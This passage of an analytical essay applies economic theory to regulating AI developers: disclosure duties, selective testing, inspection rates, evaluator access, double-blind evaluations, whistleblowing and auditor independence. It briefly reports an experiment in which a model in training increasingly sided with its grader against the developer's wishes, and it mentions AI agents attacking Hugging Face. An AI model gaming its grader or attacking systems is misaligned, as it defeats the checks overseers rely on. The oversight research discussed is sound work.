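The first condition probably fails too, since developers often have a hunch about their systems before any formal test. Suppose half of the developers in variant B know that their risk is below 0.5 and the rest know that it is above. With a fully enforced duty, the low-risk developers test, because they expect a restriction of 0.25 if they do and 0.5 if they don't. The regulator can then infer that the untested systems are the riskier half, and restricts them at 0.75. Their developers still don't test, because they expect a restriction of 0.75 whether they test or not. The regulator's expected loss is only 0.010, far less than if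 nobody had a hunch, but it learns nothing more about the systems that most need investigating. Bar-Gill and Porat find the same pattern when a survey is useful mainly for repairs. Owners who suspect a problem avoid the survey, and some who don't suspect one pay for it needlessly to distinguish themselves from those who do.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), testing costs some firms more than others. More firms test under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, but they suppress the bad results, so either regime can be better for society. The table shows the regulator's expected loss in a version of variant B where testing is easy for half of the developers and impossible for the rest, and the regulator can't see who has tested.

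| Why developers test | No duty to disclose | Fully enforced duty |
|---|---|---|
| Only to influence the regulator | 0.057 | 0.083 |
| For their own reasons anyway | 0.057 | 0.042 |

AI developers have their own reasons to run some tests. A company needs to know how well its model writes code, and in testing this it will almost inevitably learn something about the model's ability to attack software. It has much less commercial use for an estimate of how much the model would help an amateur make a pathogen, so a duty to disclose seems more likely to discourage that kind of research.

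### Testing without finding out

A developer that prefers ignorance can still test its models, using a test that is unlikely to find anything. If half of all models are dangerous and a test catches one dangerous model in ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 50% to 47%. A regulator that wrongly believed the test caught nine in ten would put the chance at 9%. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers choose what to reveal, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass.

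A company can also decide how strong a result has to be before it counts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance when they measured benefits to users' well-being. Studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter one. The election studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, a result that was significant until the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Such corrections are good practice, but a company that makes them only when it studies harms will find fewer harms.

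A developer can also stop testing at a convenient moment. Suppose half of all models are safe and the regulator approves a model once it is 75% sure the model is safe. The developer runs one small test after another and publishes every result, stopping when the regulator is 75% sure or when the model is certain to be dangerous. Two thirds of all models then win approval, and a quarter of those are dangerous, even though the regulator has seen every result and interpreted it correctly. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) shows that an agent whose tests are visible may stop even when further tests could benefit both sides. A later version (Herresthal, 2022) finds that hidden testing can leave both sides better off if the decision maker was already inclined to keep the product.

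Reporting the best of several runs is more harmful because the regulator draws the wrong conclusion. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and a noisy test passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. A regulator that sees one pass and thinks there was one run calculates the chance of danger as

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 18%.

If the developer was in fact prepared to run the test five times and report any pass, a dangerous model had a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of producing one, and a safe model was almost certain to. The true chance of danger is

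0.67 / (0.67 + 1) = 40%.

Every document the regulator has seen is genuine, but it still thinks the model is less than half as likely to be dangerous as it really is.

A regulator that knew about the five runs could correct for them, but people don't always do so. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), choosing which evidence to show often distorted communication more than outright concealment did, and some receivers didn't correct for this selection enough.

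### What companies have done with bad news

Companies in other industries have often hidden their findings about risks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how asbestos companies were among the first to notice the damage to workers' lungs, and how Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s, but neither industry disclosed its findings. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) includes two cases from the drug industry. Merck delayed the release of trial data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and according to legal filings, GSK concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

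Similar accounts have come from technology companies. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents showing that the company had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health without publishing the results. More recently, four Meta staff members gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual reality products. They said that Meta had deleted or edited evidence, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

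In most of these cases, companies looked for risks and then kept quiet about what they found. The alleged advice from Meta's lawyers is the only case of a company avoiding the research, and the reported motive was concern about regulators in general, not a specific duty to publish. So there is much better evidence that companies hide bad results than that disclosure laws stop them from testing, partly because research that never happened leaves few documents to leak.

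Companies do have an incentive to avoid creating records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal guide that warns companies about engineers who report possible design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. The paper cites Grimshaw v. Ford (1981) as an example of how internal warnings can help a company's opponents win. An engineer who avoids writing such emails may still know about the danger, but a later duty to hand over documents will produce no record of it.

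### Making it worthwhile to look

Courts sometimes punish a firm over risks it should have known about. In 2019, a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint sold decades earlier. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) starts from this case and examines how penalties could induce a firm to investigate before it launches a product.

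In one model, a firm has a private hunch about whether its product is dangerous and can gather more evidence at a steady cost before launching or abandoning it. The regulator can see how strong the firm's evidence was, and fine the firm, only after damage occurs, and the fine is capped well below the damage. If there is no fine, the firm launches immediately without investigating. If the regulator always imposes the maximum fine, the firm still investigates too little, provided the ratio of damage to society's benefit exceeds the ratio of the maximum fine to the firm's profit.

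The solution is to reduce the fine for firms that had stronger evidence of safety at launch. Suppose a product earns $10 million, has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and leads to a $40 million fine if it is. A $3 million test catches 80% of dangerous products. Launching without the test is worth $6 million to the firm on average. Testing first, and launching only after a pass, is worth $5.4 million, so the firm skips the test. If the regulator waives the fine for firms that tested and passed, testing is worth $6.2 million, so the firm tests and the chance of launching a dangerous product falls from 10% to 2%.

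Poggi and Strulovici also show that the regulator doesn't need to ask the firm for its hunch, because a single schedule of fines achieves whatever a menu of reports and fines could. Firms with worse hunches gather more evidence before they launch, whereas under the duty to disclose in variant B, developers with bad hunches were the ones that didn't test.

However, the whole scheme relies on payments. The closest equivalent without money would be to restrict a developer's later models after an accident, but less severely if the developer had investigated thoroughly. Like the fine, this threat has an upper limit, and it works only if the developer survives the accident.

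### Requiring, registering and reporting tests

A regulator could require the test as well as the disclosure. In the example with the test that costs 0.02, this reduces the regulator's loss to zero. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms find out, but their examples show how limited that control can be. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. The problem is harder for AI regulators, because they can require tests only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

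If the regulator can see whether a developer has tested, a small incentive may be enough. Suppose the regulator promises to restrict untested systems at 0.53 instead of 0.5. A developer that tests and discloses has an expected loss of 0.52, so it now prefers to test. The promise is easy to keep, since applying it to a developer that refused to test would add only 0.0009 to the regulator's expected loss. But the developer will run the cheapest test that qualifies, so the regulator still has to define which tests qualify.

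Casper and colleagues want governments to require risk assessments and documentation now, without waiting for proof that the risks are serious. They argue that a shortage of evidence is a good reason to adopt rules that produce it, and that such rules burden companies much less than limits on what they may build. Critics worry that the documents will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a fair answer, but a developer in variant B would write as little as possible to avoid supplying such evidence, so the rules would have to specify what an assessment must contain.

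Registration addresses the problem of developers running several tests and reporting only the best result. Before starting a test, the developer tells the regulator what it will measure and what will count as a pass. If the register lists five tests and the developer reports one pass, officials know to ask about the other four.

Experience with drug trials suggests that registration is not enough. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials due to report results to the US authorities in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% did so within the one-year deadline. They also analyse what happens when a company registers its first test and can then run more in private. If outsiders know the maximum number of extra tests it can run, the company can remove doubts about hidden results by running that many and disclosing them all, even if the extra tests are uninformative. If only the company knows the maximum,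 it often can't remove those doubts, which may then reduce the benefit it gets from its public test.

AI developers seem to be in the second position. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs patients and hospitals, but a developer can rerun an automated test overnight without any outsider knowing how often. It can also try several versions of a test in private and register the one its model passes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise this concern about social media companies, which can refine a study's design before they announce it.

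Requiring developers to report every result would in principle prevent selective reporting, but this is the strictest duty to disclose, so it gives them the strongest reason not to test. It therefore needs to be paired with a requirement to run certain tests. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) studies a weaker rule, under which anyone who shows one result must also show all the earlier ones. A developer could then no longer hide four failed runs and show only the fifth, but it could still disclose results up to an early pass and hide whatever it found later.

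Bar-Gill and Porat propose that sellers should have to disclose bad news only after the contract is signed. This encourages sellers to investigate more than they would under a duty to disclose beforehand, but less than they would under no duty at all. For AI, this would mean reporting bad results after the release decision. If the regulator could still withdraw the model, developers would fear the late report almost as much as an early one. If the regulator couldn't, the report would come too late to prevent the release.

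## How can the regulator make reports checkable?

A regulator can require tests and keep a register of them, but it still depends on the developer to report the results truthfully. It can discourage lies without fines by inspecting some reports and delaying releases by any developer it catches lying. How many reports it has to inspect depends on how often an inspection finds a hidden danger and how long the regulator can delay a release.

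### How many reports to inspect

A developer with a dangerous system is thinking of reporting that it is safe. If nobody finds out, it can launch a month early, which counts as a gain of 1. If an inspection exposes the lie, the developer gains nothing and has to wait four extra months, a loss of 4. When the regulator inspects a share p of all "safe" reports, the lie is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p.

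This is negative once p exceeds 1/5. Inspecting slightly more than one report in five is therefore enough to deter the lie, as long as developers can't predict which reports the regulator will pick.

The share of "safe" reports inspected, multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds the danger, must exceed 1/(1 + L), where L is the loss from getting caught. For example, if L is 4 and an inspection finds the danger only half the time, the regulator has to inspect more than two in five of these reports. The table shows the share that the regulator has to exceed.

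| Loss if caught | Inspection always finds the danger | Inspection finds it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | not possible |
| 0.5 | 67% | not possible |

The bottom row may be the realistic one, because the limit on GPT-5.6 Sol lasted about half a month. If a government can't hold a model back for longer than that, it has to inspect two thirds of all reports to deter the lie, even if its inspectors catch every danger. If they miss half the dangers, even inspecting every report won't deter it.

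The regulator also has to commit to inspecting. If the threat works, inspectors never find a lie, and a regulator with a small budget will be tempted to stop looking. Suppose a perfect inspection costs the regulator 1 unit and exposing a false report saves it 20. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of "safe" reports are false, so a regulator that can't commit ends up tolerating about that share of false reports. A law that fixes the share of reports to inspect would avoid this.

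### Saving on checks

The regulator needs fewer checks if it offers a default restriction that requires no check. In variant B, where every developer wants as little restriction as possible, suppose the default is 0.75. A developer that claims a risk below 0.5 instead gets a restriction equal to its claim, but the regulator may check the claim and bans the system if it is false. The regulator must check often enough that a developer that lies faces an average restriction of at least 0.75. It must therefore check a claim of 0 75% of the time and a claim of just under 0.5 about half the time.

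Developers with risks above 0.5 then accept the default, which equals their average risk, and the regulator doesn't have to check them. It checks a third of all systems, and its expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.010 (not counting the cost of the checks).

| Default restriction | Claims the regulator will consider | Share of systems checked | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | below 0.2 | 11% | 0.043 |
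| 0.75 | below 0.5 | 33% | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | below 0.8 | 64% | 0.0007 |
| 1 | all | 100% | 0 |

In the last row the default is a ban, so a developer with a risk of 1 loses nothing by lying, and the regulator has to check every claim. Under a milder default, the most dangerous developers would have something to lose by lying.

A default also helps when several companies compete for one thing. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) proves this for a decision maker that can check claims at a cost but can't use payments. For example, suppose a government will install one of two companies' models in its hospitals. Each company wants the contract and knows how much its own model would be worth to the government, a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A check reveals the value exactly and costs 0.08.

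If the government accepts the companies' claims without checking them, both claim their model is worth 1. If it always checks the higher claim and awards the contract only when that claim is true, both report honestly. The better model is worth 0.667 on average, which leaves 0.587 after the cost of the check.

The government does better still by naming a favourite in advance. If the rival claims less than 0.4, the favourite gets the contract without a check. Otherwise the government checks whichever company made the higher claim and gives it the contract if the claim is true. This is worth 0.608 on average, and the government checks only 60% of the time. The favourite has no reason to lie, because it wins anyway when the rival's claim is low and otherwise has to pass a check to win. The rival has no reason to lie either, because it always has to pass a check to win.

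The threshold is 0.4 because, when the rival is worth that much, the government is indifferent between choosing the favourite without a check and using a check to choose the better of the two. The favourite is worth 0.5 on average. The better of the two is worth 0.58 on average, which is also 0.5 after subtracting 0.08 for the check.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that every optimal scheme is either of this kind or a random mixture of such schemes. The favourite should be the company whose model is likely to be better, whose value is less uncertain, or whose claims are more expensive to check. The theory assumes that each company's checking cost is fixed, but a real AI developer can raise that cost by refusing access. Favouring developers that do this would reward secrecy, so the regulator should probably count only the costs that a cooperative developer couldn't avoid.

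Sometimes the regulator can check a report only after it has decided, and can impose only a limited penalty. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies this case when many candidates compete for a prize. The best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. Giving weaker candidates some chance of winning honestly presumably reduces their motive to lie, which a small penalty can't do alone.

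### Checks that expose only some lies

Many checks can expose a large lie but not a small one. Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) introduced partial verification, in which the claims a party can make depend on the truth. It also showed that the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only schemes that make honesty the best choice, may then fail.

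Suppose three developers have systems with risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Inspectors can tell 0.8 from 0.2, but they can't tell either from 0.5. The developer at 0.8 can therefore claim a risk of 0.5 without being caught, but not 0.2, while the developer at 0.5 can claim 0.2 without being caught. The regulator wants to release the two safer systems and ban the most dangerous one.

No scheme that keeps every developer honest can release the system at 0.5 and block the one at 0.8. If the regulator releases a system whose developer claims 0.5, the developer at 0.8 will claim 0.5 too. The regulator can instead set a rule that releases a system only if its developer claims 0.2. The developer at 0.5 will then claim 0.2 and get its release, but the developer at 0.8 can't make that claim. The regulator gets the result it wanted because one developer misreports. *Classification with Strategically Withheld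 Data* (2020) uses an example with the same structure.

The usual proof of the revelation principle assumes that any developer can copy what another developer does. Under the rule that works here, the developer at 0.5 claims 0.2, and the developer at 0.8 can't copy it because it can't claim 0.2. In an honest scheme, the developer at 0.8 could copy the developer at 0.5 by claiming 0.5, which it is able to do.

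So a regulator with imperfect inspectors might do better with a strict published standard that it expects companies to meet by misreporting than with a lenient one that they meet honestly. This is an uncomfortable way to write a law, because a scrupulous developer at 0.5 would report truthfully and be banned. Finding the best scheme also becomes much harder. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly) even if the regulator has only two options and all developers want the same thing.

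The revelation principle still holds if a developer that can pass as another type, such as 0.5, can also pass as any type that 0.5 can pass as. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) argues that real situations commonly meet an equivalent condition. It is enough that everyone can hand over all their documents, because each document rules out the developer types that lack it.

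A short review can violate that condition because there isn't time to look at everything. Suppose that a safe model has two clean test logs, a dangerous one has one clean log and one bad one, and the inspector can read only one log. If the developer chooses the log, the two models look the same. If the developer first has to say whether the model is safe and the inspector then picks a log at random, the inspector exposes the dangerous model half the time. Bull and Watson prove that when parties can't show everything, it is enough to consider schemes in which the parties make their claims, get a private reply, and then produce evidence.

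### What outside evaluators need to see

An inspector's chance of finding a danger depends heavily on what they can see. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access for outside evaluators. They think these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

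| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey box: see some internals and train the model further | Substantial, such as the methods behind internal tests | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White box: see and change all the internals | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result |

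Even black-box access varies in how much it reveals. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may be unable to, or its safety training may be stopping it. An evaluator can tell which more easily with a version not trained to refuse, with the safety filters switched off, or with access to the model's written reasoning.

Grey-box access can include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use these to calculate how likely a dangerous answer is, even if it's so rare that thousands of attempts wouldn't produce it. Further training on the evaluator's own data can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine and alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, which sometimes uncovers behaviour that questioning the model doesn't reveal.

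Evaluators also need enough time to test a model. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer evaluation may delay the launch, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

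In the inspection example, if better access raised the chance of finding a danger from 50% to 80%, the regulator would have to inspect only 25% of reports instead of 40%.

Testing only the finished model may also be too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to see intermediate versions, training data and records of how developers responded to warning signs. MINT Research's *Apollo Research wants outside auditors inside frontier training runs* describes the proposal and one of Apollo's experiments on an OpenAI model in training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Apollo worries that later training could hide such behaviour before anyone outside the company tests the model.

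### A test with hidden questions

Developers rarely let a model's weights leave their own computers. Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions from developers, because a developer that has seen the questions can train the model to answer them well. Models can also be trained on test questions by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models.

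In August 2026 Google and several partners announced a double-blind method for evaluating AI models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

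Both tests used a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with a key that exists only inside the chip, so even the company that runs the data centre can't read the contents. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to, and sends in its questions or weights only if the two fingerprints match.

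The code each side brings may also contain trade secrets. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code, while a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This lets an evaluator approve the code without seeing the hidden parts. Once both sides have approved everything, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

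The pilot fell short of this design in several ways, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Some of Google's code used proprietary methods, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, and in this pilot the cloud company, Google, was also the company under test. The test needed only one graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need many. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

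Still, the pilot went well beyond the 2024 trial described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, in which Anthropic and the British institute used only public material. The pilot shows that a developer can let outsiders test a commercial model without revealing secrets that would otherwise give it a reason to stay silent.

But it told the public and regulators little about Gemini, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and nobody published a score. A regulator would want to receive the result directly and to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using the same kind of hardware to let users verify that they are using a model that passed the audit.

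### Reports from employees

None of these tests can show what a company's managers knew or which results they left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They consider the top two unachievable for now, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Until that level is achievable, the company's own employees are the most likely to know about a deception.

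Employees can tell the regulator that evidence exists, which makes a developer's silence more suspicious. If employees' reports made the regulator 99% sure that evidence exists, instead of 80%, the cut-off above which developers in variant B hide it would rise from 0.69 to 0.91.

Employees can also help the regulator choose which reports to inspect. Suppose one in ten "safe" reports is false, and employees complain about half of the false reports and, by mistake or out of spite, about 5% of the true ones. They then complain about 9.5% of all reports, and slightly more than half of those are false. If the regulator inspects only the reports that draw complaints, and an inspection finds the danger behind a false report half the time, a developer that lies has a 25% chance of getting caught. With a loss of 4, that is enough to deter it from lying. If the regulator chose reports at random, it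 would have to inspect more than 40% of them to deter lying.

This works only if employees come forward. If fear of dismissal makes them complain about only 30% of false reports instead of 50%, the chance of getting caught falls to 15% and developers again do better by lying. This is the practical reason to protect employees who report, whether by law or by contract. The regulator also has to keep following up complaints after the threat of getting caught has deterred lying, even though almost all of them will then be mistaken.

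A developer can respond to protected reporting by telling fewer employees about bad results. If 50 employees know about a bad result and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39%. If only five know, the chance is 5%. Secrecy makes the danger harder to fix, but a company that cares mainly about its launch date might accept that. Lee's model of a seller who fears a whistle-blower suggests that protected reporting may also discourage testing.

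Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions. Routine interviews could give staff some protection, because a company can't easily tell who revealed a problem if the auditor spoke to everyone.

### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

A developer that can choose its evaluator will prefer one that finds few dangers. In the inspection example, if the evaluator finds only one danger in five, the developer is indifferent between lying and reporting truthfully even when every report is inspected.

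Some proposals would have AI developers hire government-licensed private verifiers. A bill before the US Congress would require the largest developers to do so, and Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that competition among verifiers would push standards down because lenient verifiers would get more work. Weil compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated.

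Developers can also influence an outside review by negotiating its scope, which is subtler than securing a lenient grade. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. This works well for ordinary accidents, but the premium depends on what the developer can show, so insurance reintroduces the monetary incentive that a regulator without transfers lacks. Weil also concedes that insurers would have little reason to price extreme catastrophes correctly, because they, like the developers, could not pay the full damages. For those risks, Weil would add public oversight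 and require insurers to disclose their assessments.

Another reply, suggested by Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, is pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". A regulator could collect a fixed levy from all developers and assign the evaluators itself. The levy wouldn't be a transfer in the sense used here, because no company's share would depend on what it reports. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test and refuses cash from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

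Assigning evaluators seems the most important of these measures, because an evaluator can't attract more work by being lenient if the developer doesn't choose who evaluates it. An evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of a later job with the developer, and the waiting periods are meant to prevent this.

### Leaks

Deeper access gives evaluators more to leak. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a model's word probabilities may let someone work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator that stress-tests safety filters will learn how to get past them. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

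Much of this is manageable. Evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, read sensitive documents in a supervised room, and use accounts that expire. Other industries routinely share secrets with auditors in these ways. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities accredit the evaluators.

Enclaves protect test questions and model weights well but protect the findings less well. If a test reveals a working attack, somebody has to read it to confirm that it works, and that person can then leak it.

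### Scarce public expertise

A government that doesn't understand AI well enough to regulate it directly may not be able to supervise private evaluators either. Weil argues against licensing on these grounds, since a public body good enough to catch lenient evaluators would remove much of the reason for hiring them. This is a real concern in the United States, where the testing body has only $10 million a year.

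Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit that oversees AI auditors, modelled on the body that does this for accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could presumably pay better and hire faster than a government department, but it would recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers and the evaluators.

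However, judging evaluators can be easier than doing their work. A regulator could hide known dangers in models and count how many the evaluators find. An evaluator that finds half of such dangers has an 87% chance of finding at least eight out of twenty, while one that finds a fifth has a 3% chance. The regulator would also learn the evaluators' detection rate, which it needs to decide how many reports to inspect. The test would work only if evaluators could not tell planted cases from real ones, and their scores would be weak evidence of how well they find dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

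## Does it help to ask several developers the same question?

Besides using outside evaluators, a regulator can check a developer's report by asking another developer that knows the same facts, which requires no inspectors. Several developers may know the answer when the question concerns a whole technology, such as whether models of a certain size can help an amateur make a pathogen. In theory, two unverifiable reports can reveal the exact risk in variant A, where a single report leaves an expected loss of 0.031. But this result fails if the developers' information differs even slightly. A second developer helps more reliably if it has evidence and wants the regulator to see it.

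### Believing the higher report

Suppose two developers in variant A both know that the risk is 0.6, and both want a restriction of 0.5. The regulator asks them separately and sets the restriction at the higher of the two reports. If one developer reports 0.6, the other can't lower the restriction by reporting less, and reporting more would raise it further above 0.5. Neither developer gains by lying alone, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the regulator's expected loss falls to zero.

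The size of the bias doesn't matter. Two variant B developers, which want no restriction at all, would be in the same position, even though the regulator could learn nothing by talking to either one alone.

Battaglini describes this rule and two of its weaknesses in the working version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999). One is that developers risk nothing by lying. A developer that reports 0.5 instead of 0.6 never does worse, and does better whenever the other developer also reports less than 0.6. If both report 0.5, both get exactly what they want, so the rule gives them a reason to agree on an answer beforehand.

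The other weakness is that both developers have to know the same number. Suppose each has a small chance of misreading its test results and arriving at an arbitrary figure. Honest reports will then sometimes differ. If one developer reports 0.6 and the other 0.3, one of them has made a mistake, but the regulator can't tell which, so its best estimate is the midpoint, 0.45. But if the regulator averages the reports, each developer can again influence the restriction. When one developer reports 0.6, the other can bring the restriction down to exactly 0.5 by reporting 0.4.

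Battaglini proves that if such errors are possible, however rare, two experts reporting on a single number can't both be honest in equilibrium. If both biases are large enough, no other equilibrium fully reveals the number either. Real developers use different tests on different models, so their estimates will differ much more often than rare errors would cause. A second report still helps to cancel random errors, but it doesn't cancel a bias that both developers share, since the average of two reports that are each 0.1 too low is too low by the same amount.

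Experts with opposite biases can also reveal everything in theory. Battaglini's condition is that the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible risks (0.5 in the running example). A developer that wants 0.1 less restriction than the regulator and a critic that wants 0.1 more would easily meet it. However, the regulator must respond to some disagreements by assuming an extreme risk, and this arrangement is also vulnerable to small errors.

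### Private questions and public hearings

The higher-report rule also requires that neither developer hears the other's answer first. At a public hearing, the first developer could testify that the risk is 0.5. The second, which also wants a restriction of 0.5, would agree, and the regulator would have two matching reports, both too low.

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses two experts who advise a decision maker one after the other. Both experts know the exact truth, which is again a single number. The decision maker never learns everything from one round of advice. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with rebuttals may reveal the whole truth.

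These results are also weaker when the experts' information contains errors. A doctoral thesis by Glynia (2022) finds that full revelation is impossible when experts speak in turn and have imperfect information. Even partial revelation then requires that the experts have opposed biases and that everyone knows how error-prone their information is.

A regulator that questions two developers with similar interests should do so separately and in private, and shouldn't expect to learn much. A public hearing makes more sense when the witnesses have different interests.

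### Different questions for different developers

The regulator can avoid conflicting answers by asking each developer a different question. Suppose it must set one restriction for cyber risk and another for biological risk, and two developers know both risks. One sells a coding tool and wants the cyber restriction 0.1 lower than the regulator does, but agrees with the regulator about biological risk. The other sells a model for laboratories and agrees with the regulator about cyber risk, but not about biological risk. The regulator can ask the coding company about biological risk and the company that sells to laboratories about cyber risk. Each answers honestly because its answer affects only the restriction on which it agrees with the regulator.

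The published version of Battaglini's paper (2002) shows that this works far more generally, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose the coding company wants the cyber restriction 0.1 lower and the biological one 0.05 lower, while the laboratory company wants them 0.05 and 0.1 lower. Each company now disagrees with the regulator about both restrictions, but some combinations of the two are still free of conflict. The regulator therefore asks the coding company for an average of the two risks in which biology counts double, and the laboratory company for one in which cyber counts double.

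If the cyber risk is 0.6 and the biological risk 0.3, the honest answers are 0.4 and 0.5. The regulator can work out both risks from these:

cyber = 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6

biology = 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3

If the coding company reports 0.35 instead of 0.4, the biological restriction drops to 0.2, but the cyber restriction rises to 0.65. The company prefers 0.5 for cyber and 0.25 for biology, so its loss, the sum of the squared distances from those targets, doubles from 0.0125 to 0.025. Reporting 0.45 would give the same loss. Any lie that loosens one restriction tightens the other, and the regulator has chosen the question so that the company never gains from this tradeoff.

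This arrangement tolerates errors because the answers can't contradict each other. Battaglini also shows in the 1999 version that, with squared losses like these, one of the two experts would have a reason to break any joint plan to lie. The experts don't need to know each other's exact preferences, but the regulator has to know the direction of both biases.

The biases also have to point in different directions. If both companies want both restrictions lower by the same amount, the regulator ends up asking them the same question and can't separate the two risks. In theory, a tiny difference in direction is enough, but the method then magnifies mistakes. Suppose one company wants reductions of 0.10 and 0.09 and the other wants 0.09 and 0.10. The regulator then asks for two nearly identical averages and has to separate the risks using the small gap between them. An unintentional error of 0.01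 in the coding company's answer would move the cyber restriction by 0.09 and the biological one by 0.10, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 in the previous example. AI developers that would all like lighter rules on everything may be close to this case.

Battaglini's result also assumes that each risk can take any value. When risks must lie between 0 and 1, a lie can produce an impossible answer, such as a negative risk, and the regulator's response to that answer may give developers a new reason to lie. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) therefore re-examined when full revelation is possible if risks are limited to a range.

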